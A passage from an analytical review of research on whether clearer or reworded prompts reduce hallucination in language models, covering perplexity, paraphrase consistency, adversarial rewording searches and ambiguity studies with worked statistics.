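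In the attribution charts for 11 models in the paper's appendix, "Boston Tea" scores higher after pauses are added. The charts show that pauses change which words influence the output, but not that they make the answers more accurate. Together, the results are weak evidence that rephrasing reduced hallucination in models from 2024 and earlier, and they don't show that better comprehension was the reason.

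### Perplexity of the prompt

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. For a prompt with tokens *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, it is

$$\text{PPL}(c) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p(c_i \mid c_1 \dots c_{i-1})} \right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a model gives the tokens of a three-token prompt probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The prompt's perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a rare name with a probability of 1/1,000 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to the cube root of 8,000, which is 20.

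Perplexity may be a flawed measure of clarity. Adding the name "Dartmouth" to a question about the Tea Party ships may make the question less predictable, but it also clarifies which ship the user means.

The idea that low-perplexity prompts work better comes from Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They suspected that models do better with prompts worded like their training data. Exact matches were too rare to test this directly (only 9 of their 108 prompts for one task appeared in the training data of OPT, an open model), so they used perplexity instead. They wrote a few prompts for each task, generated around 100 variants with GPT-3 and machine translation, and tested them on three sizes of OPT and on Bloom, another open model.

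The largest OPT model sorted news stories by topic with 41% accuracy when given the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% accuracy when given "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the prompts for that task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Other tasks fitted the theory less well. For film reviews, the same model gave the correct label a higher probability when the prompt had a higher perplexity. In word translation, part of the correlation came from quotation marks. Prompts that put the word in quotation marks had lower perplexity and worked better, and the correlation was weaker when all the prompts had them. Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity raised average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, compared with handwritten prompts.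 But for individual tasks, the change ranged from a gain of 10.2 points to a loss of 12.5.

Later tests that controlled the wording more tightly did not confirm the general rule. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts that differed in one feature at a time, such as tense or the choice of a synonym. They tested five models on six sets of questions, giving 30 rank correlations between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy. Six were significant in the direction that Gonen and colleagues predicted, nine were significant in the opposite direction, and 15 were not significant. Small changes in wording may produce only small differences in perplexity, which would make a real relationship harder to find. That wouldn't explain why more of the significant correlations contradicted the prediction than supported it.

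Those two studies measured how well a prompt works over hundreds of examples. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, studied something closer to the situation of a user rewording a single question. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, corrected them by hand, and calculated the correlation between perplexity and answer quality separately for each request. In the Llama 2 models, about 45% of requests showed little or no correlation, and the rest were split almost evenly between positive and negative. With only 11 wordings per request, many of these correlations would arise by chance. Even if some are real, perplexity doesn't help a user who can't tell in advance whether higher or lower is better.

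Some evidence does suggest that lowering a prompt's perplexity helps. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) used one model to paraphrase instructions while the model that would carry them out steered the wording towards lower perplexity. The rewritten instructions improved performance on a range of tasks. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the prompts, but the rewriting may also have changed other properties of the prompts.

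These studies measured accuracy on set tasks or the general quality of answers, not hallucination. Picking the wrong category for a news story is an error, but it isn't much like inventing a shipowner. Prompt perplexity has at best an inconsistent link to performance and no demonstrated link to invented facts.

Hallucination studies that use perplexity usually measure that of the answer, not the question. *RePPL* (2025) reports how well answer perplexity separates true answers from hallucinations in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, answer perplexity scored 70 on one set of questions and 79 on another. For longer texts about science, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between the perplexity of the text and its factual accuracy. Neither result shows that a more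 predictable question makes a true answer more likely.

Rewriting by a model also tends to lower a text's perplexity, whether or not it makes the text clearer. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of personal narratives before and after GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote them. The average fell from 22.8 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude and 21.8 for Gemini. If the same is true of questions, a rewritten prompt that works better will often have a lower perplexity, even when the lower perplexity has nothing to do with the improvement.

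### Asking the model whether it understands

A user can skip the calculations and ask the model to rate a question's clarity or choose the clearer of two versions. This also works with closed models, but it is useful only if the model's ratings or choices predict how well it will answer.

Cao and colleagues tested this by showing models two wordings of the same request and asking which would lead to a more helpful and accurate response. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) chose the better-performing wording 50.2% of the time and the largest Llama 2 model 53.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the choice was between the best and worst of the 11 wordings, ChatGPT scored 51.0% and the Llama model 58.9%.

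The Llama 2 models were no better at improving prompts than at choosing between them. When they rewrote the requests for their own use, their answers got worse. The largest model's average score against GPT-4 Turbo, where 50 would mean equal quality, fell from 29.2 to 15.7. This counts against the idea that a model can identify the wording it needs, but the result is old and current models may do better.

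Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether a model's statements about language reflect its own internal probabilities. They gave 21 open models pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, then asked it which was better English. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but agreement between them was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

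Song and colleagues then checked whether a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. The judgements seemed to draw on general knowledge about language that similar models share, rather than on special access to the model's own workings. They note that other researchers have found signs of self-knowledge in models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour, so the ability may be trainable.

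If judgements of clarity work the same way, a model asked to rate a question is assessing the wording, much as an editor would. Its assessment might still be useful, since a model could correctly point out that "it" has no clear referent without access to its own internal state. But a rating of 9 out of 10 wouldn't measure how well that model had understood the question, and another model's rating might be just as informative.

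A restatement gives the user something to check. If a model restates "Who owned the ships?" as "Who sailed the ships?", the user can see the mistake without relying on the model's self-assessment. However, a correct restatement doesn't guarantee that the model has the information needed to answer, or that it will answer correctly. Asking for a restatement also changes the text from which the model answers, as in the Rephrase and Respond method, so it is an intervention as well as a measurement. The results from Cao and colleagues and Song and colleagues concern the quality of answers and judgements of grammar. Neither group tested whether restatements or clarity ratings predict hallucination.

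## Comprehension as giving the same answer however the question is worded

Researchers can also judge comprehension by a model's behaviour, without tracing its calculations or asking it to assess a prompt. A model that understands what users want should give the same answer to two wordings of one request and different answers to different requests. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) defines comprehension this way and provides a way to measure how closely models meet the definition.

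### Consistency and sensitivity

Their example is a traveller who wants to cross an airport quickly. The traveller might ask "Is there any way to get to Terminal B faster?" or "Terminal B is so far—any shortcuts?" Kunievsky and Evans call the purpose behind both questions the intent. A model understands users' intent, by their definition, if it meets two conditions:

1. *Consistency*: two prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of answers.
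2. *Sensitivity*: two prompts with different intents produce different distributions.

The conditions concern distributions because models usually sample their answers. If a model recommends the shuttle bus 70% of the time for one wording, it should recommend it equally often for the other. Without the sensitivity condition, a model could pass by giving every user the same reply.

A model would fail the strict consistency condition if a small change in wording made it write "3" instead of "three" slightly more often. Kunievsky and Evans therefore add a looser version. An evaluator decides which prompts share an intent and converts each answer to a value, such as a number or a category, and only the distributions of values have to match across those prompts. A still looser version lets the distributions differ slightly.

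Correctness plays no part in any of this, which avoids the circular reasoning of judging comprehension by wrong answers.

But the definition risks being circular. Kunievsky and Evans also write that two prompts share an intent if the model reliably gives both the same distribution of answers. By that rule, a question about a coin toss has the same intent as a question about whether a random number is positive, provided both ask for a 1 or a 0. If a model's own answers determined which prompts share an intent, no model could fail the consistency condition. The experiments avoid this problem by using a separate judge.

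### Splitting the variation in answers

No real model meets the conditions exactly, so Kunievsky and Evans measure how far it falls short. They give each answer a numerical value *v* and split its variance into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I(\mathrm{E}[v \mid I])}_{\text{intent sensitivity}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_I[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathrm{E}[v \mid p])]}_{\text{articulation sensitivity}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_I\mathrm{E}_{p \mid I}[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)]}_{\text{residual uncertainty}}$$

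Here *I* is an intent, *p* is one wording of it, and E means an average. Intent sensitivity is the variation between the average answers to different intents. Articulation sensitivity is the variation between the average answers to different wordings of the same intent. Residual uncertainty is the variation that remains between answers when the model gets the same prompt repeatedly.

Suppose the traveller wants to know whether they can walk to Terminal B in ten minutes, and then whether they can do it in two minutes. Each question has two wordings. "Yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.

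| Question | Chance of "yes", first wording | Chance of "yes", second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes? | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Two minutes? | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The overall average is 0.5, and each question's average is 0.3 away from it, so intent sensitivity is 0.3² = 0.09. The first question's wordings are each 0.1 away from its average, so their variance is 0.01. The variance between the second question's wordings is 0. Articulation sensitivity is the mean of these two variances, 0.005. A yes-or-no answer with a chance *q* of "yes" has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), so the four prompts have residual variances of 0.09, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.155. The three parts add up to the total variance, 0.25.

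Intent accounts for 36% of the total, wording for 2% and residual uncertainty for 62%. Although wording's share is small, the second wording of the ten-minute question triples the chance of a "no", from 10% to 30%, which might matter to a traveller.

Kunievsky and Evans also combine the shares into an index. They first calculate the fraction of prompt-dependent variation that comes from intent, which in this example is 0.09 / 0.095, or 95%. The index is the harmonic mean of that fraction and the intent share, so it is high only if both are high. Here it is 0.52.

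### Results for five Llama and Gemma models

For the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 24 estimation questions in each of five domains: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question has a slot that takes one of 12 words or phrases, and changing the phrase changes the intent. For example, one question asks for the grams of fibre in a serving of a food, and the slot takes the name of the food, such as black beans, oatmeal or avocado.

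GPT-4.1 then created new wordings by translating each question through two other languages and back into English. At least one of the two was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, because these differ so much from English. GPT-4.1 also rejected wordings that changed the question's meaning. A program selected the ten that differed most from each other out of 500 candidates per question. Three Llama models and two Gemma models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, answered each prompt 25 times, which produced about 1.77 million usable answers.

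Intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variance in the two smallest models, the Llamas with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and roughly 50% in the other three. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did about as well as the Llama with 70 billion. Wording also had more influence on the larger models, since the small models' answers hardly depended on the prompt. When the smallest Llama estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times, neither intent nor wording explained 93% of the variance.

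The effect of wording varied a lot between questions. In the most striking example, the question was how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Some wordings produced estimates of around 40 hours, some 60 to 80, and others more than 100. Wording accounted for 69% of the variance in that set of prompts, and intent accounted for 16%. In a smaller test on loan applications, the largest Llama's decisions about the same applicant also depended noticeably on the wording of the instructions.

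The average effect is less certain. The share due to wording across the five models is 16% in one robustness check and 27% in another, although both appear to use the same statistical model. Kunievsky and Evans don't explain the difference.

Some of the apparent effect of wording may come from changes in meaning. Two people compared 200 paraphrases with their originals, and at least one saw a change of intent in 25 pairs. In the printed samples, "warehouse workers" became "warehouse operators", which could mean the companies that run the warehouses, and a question about "a typical city" lost the word "typical". A model that answers the original and the paraphrase differently may have understood both. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge these changes in meaning but argue that they affect all five models alike and so shouldn't change how the models compare.

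The intent share has a similar problem, because it depends on how far apart the true answers are. One question asks for the average body mass index of several groups, including "adults" and "middle-aged adults". A model that gave almost the same number for both would be roughly right but would look insensitive to intent.

### What the measure can't say about a prompt

A model can also be consistently wrong. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020. It might give the same outdated answer to every wording of a question about 2023, and they would count that as understanding the question. Similarly, a model that gave "British companies" as the owners of the Tea Party ships, however the user worded the question, would score well for consistency while hallucinating every time.

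They suggest accounting for correctness by scoring each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Articulation sensitivity would then measure how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording. This version would be far more useful for testing whether clearer prompts reduce hallucination, but they didn't run the experiment.

Even then, the result would describe a model's behaviour over a set of prompts and wouldn't score any single prompt. In the airport example, articulation sensitivity is 0.005 whichever wording of the ten-minute question is better, and it would be the same if both were poor. A user with one question can't use it to decide whether to rewrite that question. The advice to write clearer prompts assumes that some wordings are easier for a model to understand than others, so it needs a measure of how easy each wording is to understand, which articulation sensitivity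 doesn't provide.

### Correct answers that turn wrong under a paraphrase

The estimation questions had no answer key, so they can't show how often a change in wording turns a true answer into a false one. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, measured this on SimpleQuestions and PopQA, two large sets of short factual questions, and on TruthfulQA. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly as originally worded, then counted how many it got wrong after a paraphrase that an LLM judge accepted as equivalent. The table gives the share of these questions that each model got wrong on one paraphrase and the share it got wrong on at least one of five.

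| Model | SimpleQuestions: one / five | PopQA: one / five | TruthfulQA: one / five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 40% / 87% | 38% / 82% | 48% / 87% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35% / 71% | 37% / 81% | 55% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% / 50% | 50% / 65% | 42% / 55% |
| GPT-5 | 10% / 26% | 8% / 18% | 6% / 15% |

GPT-5 was much more consistent than the small models, but it still got about a quarter of the SimpleQuestions items wrong at least once in five paraphrases. If every paraphrase had the same independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, the figure would be 41%. The errors therefore seem to cluster on certain questions, perhaps those where the model was already about equally likely to give either of two answers.

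These failure rates don't represent ordinary rewording, because Yu and colleagues trained the paraphrasing model to cause errors and instructed it to use confusing styles, such as double negatives and archaic language. The instructions may matter more than the training. When DeepSeek-V3 followed the same instructions without that training, its first paraphrase caused a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to fail on 51% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 46% for the trained paraphraser.

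GPT-5's rates are also low enough for the judge's errors to matter. The judge accepted 87% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases as equivalent, while people who checked a sample accepted 83%. If the judge accepted a few paraphrases that changed the question's meaning, they could account for much of GPT-5's 6%. GPT-5 can also answer the same question differently on separate attempts, as the consistency test by Kalai and his co-authors showed. Yu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5 changed a right answer when the wording stayed the same.

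The small models' rates are too high for these problems to explain, so wording clearly affected their answers. It is less clear what made a wording harmful. Yu and colleagues compared the paraphrases that made the smallest Qwen model fail with those that did no harm. The two groups overlapped heavily in length and in syntactic depth (the number of layers of grammatical dependence in a sentence). On average, the failing paraphrases were only slightly longer and somewhat more complex, so keeping questions short and simple would have prevented few of these failures.

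### Every wording, the average wording and the best wording

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on paraphrased questions paired with the right answers. They tested it on eight paraphrases of each question, keeping those the judge accepted, and calculated accuracy in three ways. The results below use paraphrases from their trained paraphraser.

| Share answered correctly | SimpleQuestions: before | SimpleQuestions: after | PopQA: before | PopQA: after |
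|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all wordings | 21.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Right on every wording | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Right on at least one wording | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered 38% of the SimpleQuestions items correctly on at least one wording but only 6% on every wording. For roughly a third of the questions, the result depended on the wording. The 38% assumes that someone picks the best wording after seeing which answers are right, so it probably overstates how much better prompts would help. A user who can't tell in advance which wording will work would average 21%.

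Fine-tuning nearly tripled the share of questions the model got right in every wording, while the share it got right in at least one wording fell slightly. The same pattern appeared when three other models wrote the test paraphrases. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on facts it could already produce, and the results fit that conclusion. However, they don't compare this model with one fine-tuned on the original questions alone, so practice with this type of question may explain some of the gain.

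### Searching for the worst wording

In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for rewordings that would make models fail on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In one example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" They used 347 questions on which every model they tested had ranked the right answer first. A question counted as a failure if, in at least one of 30 attempts, the model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation for it.

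| Model | Failures, original wording | Failures, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 48% | 80% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 64% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10% | 37% |

Rewording made all three models worse. But even with the original wording, the larger Llama model failed on 64% of the questions, although it had ranked the right answer first on all of them. With 30 attempts, random sampling alone produced most of its failures.

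GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano rarely failed on the original wording, but rewording raised their failure rates by at least 20 percentage points in most subjects. The exceptions were mainly subjects that depend on recalling facts, such as law and chemistry, rather than on reasoning. This difference matters because the usual advice to rephrase prompts is about invented facts.

Some of the rewordings may not have been equivalent. Liang and colleagues used a model to judge equivalence. When two people checked its judgments, one rejected 23% of the rewordings it had accepted and the other rejected 32%.

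The failing prompts were longer than the originals in most subjects and used more varied vocabulary. In a summary for the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, the lead author, Liang, writes that slightly longer or more detailed rewordings were often enough to cause errors. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that length made little difference, but the two studies used different comparisons. Liang and colleagues compared failing rewordings with the original questions, and paraphrases are often longer than originals whether they cause errors or not. Yu and colleagues compared failing paraphrases with harmless ones, which better tests whether length causes errors.

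*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applied similar searches to questions that come with a text containing the answer. The searches changed only the question, and an LLM judge decided whether each answer was faithful to the text. The table shows the share of faithful answers before and after a search adapted from SECA.

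| Model | FaithEval: before / after | ANAH-v2: before / after | FailSafeQA: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72% / 22% | 100% / 76% | 94% / 72% |
| GPT-5-chat | 92% / 38% | 100% / 90% | 96% / 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% / 48% | 100% / 86% | 100% / 84% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82% / 36% | 100% / 60% | 98% / 46% |

Three of the four models dropped most on FaithEval, the benchmark where an unfaithful answer is least likely to be false. Its texts are deliberately wrong, so a model that ignores them may give a true answer. They test whether a model follows the text it is given instead of what it learned in training.

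Many of the other failures weren't hallucinations either. Sharma and colleagues had a model classify the failures that this search caused in the commercial models. Faulty reasoning was the most common type, at 29%, and 23% of failures involved abstaining or hedging. Unsupported or invented content and misreadings of the text each made up about 11%. In the open models, abstaining and hedging made up between 33% and 56% of failures, depending on the search method, partly because several of the searches were designed to elicit the reply "Unable to answer".

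Sharma and colleagues found no general trend with model size, but they tested mostly small, fast models and left larger reasoning models to later work. Their samples were also small. They report 100 questions per benchmark, but every percentage for the commercial models is an even number, which suggests they used 50.

### Why errors caused by rewording don't show that clearer wording helps

A study that starts only with correct answers can show that some rewordings make them wrong, but it can't show whether better wording corrects wrong answers, because it has none to test.

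Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording. It gets 50 right at first. After a paraphrase, 25 of those turn wrong, which looks like a failure rate of 50%. But 25 of the 50 it first got wrong turn right, so its accuracy hasn't changed and neither wording is better. A researcher who kept only the 50 questions it first got right would see the losses and miss the gains because of this selection effect.

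The same could be true of GPT-5 in Yu and colleagues' study. It answered 5,437 of the 9,910 SimpleQuestions items correctly, but got about 540 of those wrong when each was paraphrased once. If paraphrasing also corrected 12% of its 4,473 wrong answers, its total score would stay about the same. Yu and colleagues didn't test paraphrases of the questions it first got wrong. Liang and colleagues also started from questions that the models got right. Sharma and colleagues included every question in their faithfulness figures, but they searched only for wordings that would make the answers worse.

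Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, counted changes in both directions. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases that nobody had designed to cause errors. People who checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases agreed that 92–98% of them asked exactly the same thing, depending on the benchmark. The models answered without random sampling, and for factual questions, a grader classified each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These are some of the results for SimpleQA:

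| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Most common grade differs from original | At least two different grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 19.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 1.1% | 0.9% | 21.8% | 47.2% |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy hardly changed with the wording because most of the gains and losses cancelled out, but its grade varied on 30% of the questions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning before answering also helped, but neither eliminated the inconsistency.

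The smallest Qwen3 model in the table almost never answers correctly, so when its grades differ between wordings, it has usually switched between a wrong answer and an abstention. Wording can therefore change how often a model hallucinates without changing how often it is right. It isn't clear that better wording makes a model more likely to abstain. When seven models paraphrased a question themselves before answering it, six gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones.

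Faghih and colleagues also found many questions that a model answered incorrectly as written but correctly in at least one paraphrase. They suggest that the model had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it. That is plausible for some questions, but each extra paraphrase also gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

Two tests from October 2026 also found little change on average. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, although between 8% and 23% of individual answers changed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 decision dilemmas and their paraphrases and found no reliable shift in the models' choices. Two recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, had to agree that each paraphrase was equivalent, a stricter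 check than most earlier studies used. But the dilemmas have no factual answer, and individual choices could again have changed in opposite directions without shifting the average.

None of these studies rated the wordings for clarity beforehand, so they can't show whether the clearer ones did better. On SimpleQA, rewording questions without knowing which wording was better brought little or no gain in average accuracy. For all 13 models, average accuracy over the different wordings was between 2.4 percentage points below and 0.1 points above accuracy on the original.

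## Ambiguity and missing detail

Under a fourth definition, a prompt is comprehensible if a reader can interpret it as only one definite question. This definition depends on the meaning of a single prompt, whereas articulation sensitivity describes how a model handles a set of prompts.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question has a Flesch score of 104, which makes it easier to read than the average comic, but it doesn't specify a film. Rewording it as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" specifies the film but lowers the score to 47, well below Flesch's minimum for plain English.

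Tang and colleagues require a clarification to have exactly one correct answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" has one answer but is about a different character, so it doesn't qualify. They also point out that a model may know only one of the films, in which case specifying the other won't help.

### Four problems with questions

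A question can lack a single correct answer for several reasons. In the table, the Giants example comes from Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, the president example from Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, and the other two from *What Makes a Good Query?*

| Problem | Example | Why there is no single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" | A football team and a baseball team share the name |
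| Missing detail | "Who was the president?" | The question leaves out the country and the year |
| False assumption | "Who is the king of France now?" | France has no king |
| Unanswerability | "Will Stock X crash next month?" | Nobody knows yet |

Better wording can make clear which Giants or which president the user means. The question about the king of France is already clear, but it contains a false assumption, and no paraphrase that keeps that assumption can have a true answer. The model should correct the assumption, and it should abstain from answering the question about the stock.

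Models differ greatly in how often they make up answers to questions with false assumptions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used 110 such questions, including some about things that don't exist, to test a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up an answer to 69% of them. Comparable Gemma, Llama and Ministral models did so for 7% to 26%.

Models can also give confident answers to unanswerable questions even when their internal activity distinguishes those questions from answerable ones. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters on impossible maths and coding prompts, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. A pattern of internal activity separated answerable from impossible prompts before the answer began, but the models often answered the impossible ones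 anyway. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how often the models acknowledged the problem, so clearer wording would probably not have prevented these errors.

### A study of 369,837 questions

*What Makes a Good Query?*, by William Watson, Nicole Cho and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, covers 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each question for 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether it lacked specificity or used rare words. It also wrote six paraphrases of each question and answered them. Watson and colleagues called a question "safe" if none of the six answers was a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were.

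They then used ordinal regression, a statistical method for outcomes with a natural order. It estimates how much each feature shifts a question towards "risky" when the other features stay the same:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{worse than } k)}{\Pr(k \text{ or better})} = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n - \tau_k$$

Here *k* is either "safe" or "borderline", and τ sets the baseline for each. For a yes-or-no feature, *x* is 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the size of the effect. The feature's odds ratio is exp(β).

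Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. Lack of specificity has an odds ratio of 2.38, so if a specific question has a 25% chance of being risky, an otherwise identical unspecific one has odds of 2.38 to 3, or a 44% chance. Answerability has an odds ratio of 0.33, which would reduce a 25% chance to 10%.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Change in chance of "risky" among similar questions, in percentage points (weighting / matching) |
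|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | +21.2 / +19.9 |
| Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | +10.3 / +8.3 |
| Negation | 1.36 | no estimate |
| Pronouns or similar words with no clear referent | 1.24 | +5.9 / +7.1 |
| Words with several senses | 1.10 | +1.4 / +1.6 |
| Rare words | 1.10 | +1.5 / +0.9 |
| Presupposition | 1.06 | +1.6 / +0.7 |
| Answerability | 0.33 | no estimate |

GPT-4o found a presupposition in 87% of the questions, and many of these presuppositions must be true, as in "Central America's Panama seceded from which country in 1903?" The small effect for presupposition therefore doesn't show that false assumptions are harmless. The label for words with several senses is also unreliable. GPT-4o applied it to a question about who "supervised" a sting operation, while noting that the context made the meaning clear.

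### Comparing similar questions

The odds ratios don't adjust for the dataset a question came from, or for whether it came with a passage or a list of options. The last column of the table does. For each feature, Watson and colleagues estimated every question's *propensity*, which is the chance that a question from the same dataset and with the same other features would have that feature. They then compared weighted averages:

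$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_i T_i O_i / \pi_i}{\sum_i T_i / \pi_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1 - T_i) O_i / (1 - \pi_i)}{\sum_i (1 - T_i) / (1 - \pi_i)}$$

*T* is 1 if question *i* has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, π is the question's propensity and *O* is its risk. An unspecific question with a propensity of 0.2 gets a weight of 5, because only one in five questions like it is unspecific. The weighting makes the two groups more alike in everything the researchers measured. As a check, they sorted the questions into ten bands by propensity and compared questions within each band.

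Both methods need overlap, meaning that similar questions exist with and without the feature. The share of questions with a propensity between 5% and 95% was 97% for subordinate clauses and 81% for lack of specificity, but only 34% for answerability. About 93% of the questions were answerable, and the other features largely predict which ones, so there were few comparable pairs.

The paper's main text singles out specificity and clause complexity as well supported. The appendix gives estimates for 12 of the 17 features, so these two were not the only ones with enough overlap. They stand out because their estimated effects are the largest. Simplifying clauses and adding detail might therefore both help. However, neither estimation method adjusts for how obscure the requested fact is, and unspecific questions might tend to be about subjects that GPT-4o knows less well.

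### What the "risky" label measures

To decide whether an answer is a hallucination, Watson and colleagues compare it with a reference answer:

$$h = 0.6 \times \text{judge's verdict} + 0.3 \times \text{text similarity} + 0.1 \times \text{word overlap}$$

According to the paper, an answer is a hallucination if *h* is above 0.5. But the judge's verdict is 1 for a correct answer, so this rule would count correct answers as hallucinations.

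The results suggest the analysis used the opposite of the printed rule. Among questions that came with a passage containing the answer, 69% were safe and 8% risky. Under the printed rule, this would mean that GPT-4o failed on all six paraphrases of most of these easy questions. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) also uses the same weights for a reward, where a higher score is better. The odds ratios therefore probably point in the direction the paper claims.

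The formula combines three measures, but the judge's verdict alone determines the result in every case. A favourable verdict adds 0.6, which is enough to pass the 0.5 threshold, and the other two measures add at most 0.4 together.

The judge can only mark an answer as correct or incorrect, so if GPT-4o asked which Giants the user meant, the judge would count that as a hallucination. This could inflate the effect of low specificity, though probably not by much, because Su and Cardie found that GPT-4o rarely asks. A bigger problem is that the reference answer may reflect only one reading of the question. If it is about the football team, the judge would mark a true answer about the baseball team as a hallucination.

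The result for answerability is partly circular. GPT-4o labels a question answerable if it has a verifiable answer, and the judge is instructed to mark an answer incorrect if no reference answer applies. Any response to a question without a verifiable answer is therefore unlikely to get a good grade.

The study also can't show whether rewording a question helps. It pools the answers to six paraphrases into one label, so it compares different questions, not different wordings of the same question. The features describe the original question, but GPT-4o answered the paraphrases. If a paraphrase replaced a rare word with a common one or split up a complex sentence, GPT-4o answered a question without that feature. This may have hidden some of the effect of rare words and subordinate clauses. It matters less for specificity, since a faithful paraphrase of a vague question is still vague.

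### Removing a detail from the same question

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, compared 142 complete factual questions with versions that left out the main person or thing each question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring the answers of five open models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b.

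| Outcome | Complete question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarifying question or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Removing the detail nearly halved the share of right answers, but it also slightly reduced the share of wrong ones. The models avoided some errors by asking for the missing detail. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from 39% to 52%. When a model answered both versions of a question, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right. Most of the wrong guesses contained no hedge, and only about 6% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

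The result depends heavily on how Sadi and colleagues classified requests for clarification. The two raters initially marked many of these requests as wrong, but the researchers later reclassified 238 replies to incomplete questions, a third of the total, as abstentions. Without that correction, about two-thirds of the replies would have counted as wrong instead of 34.5%.

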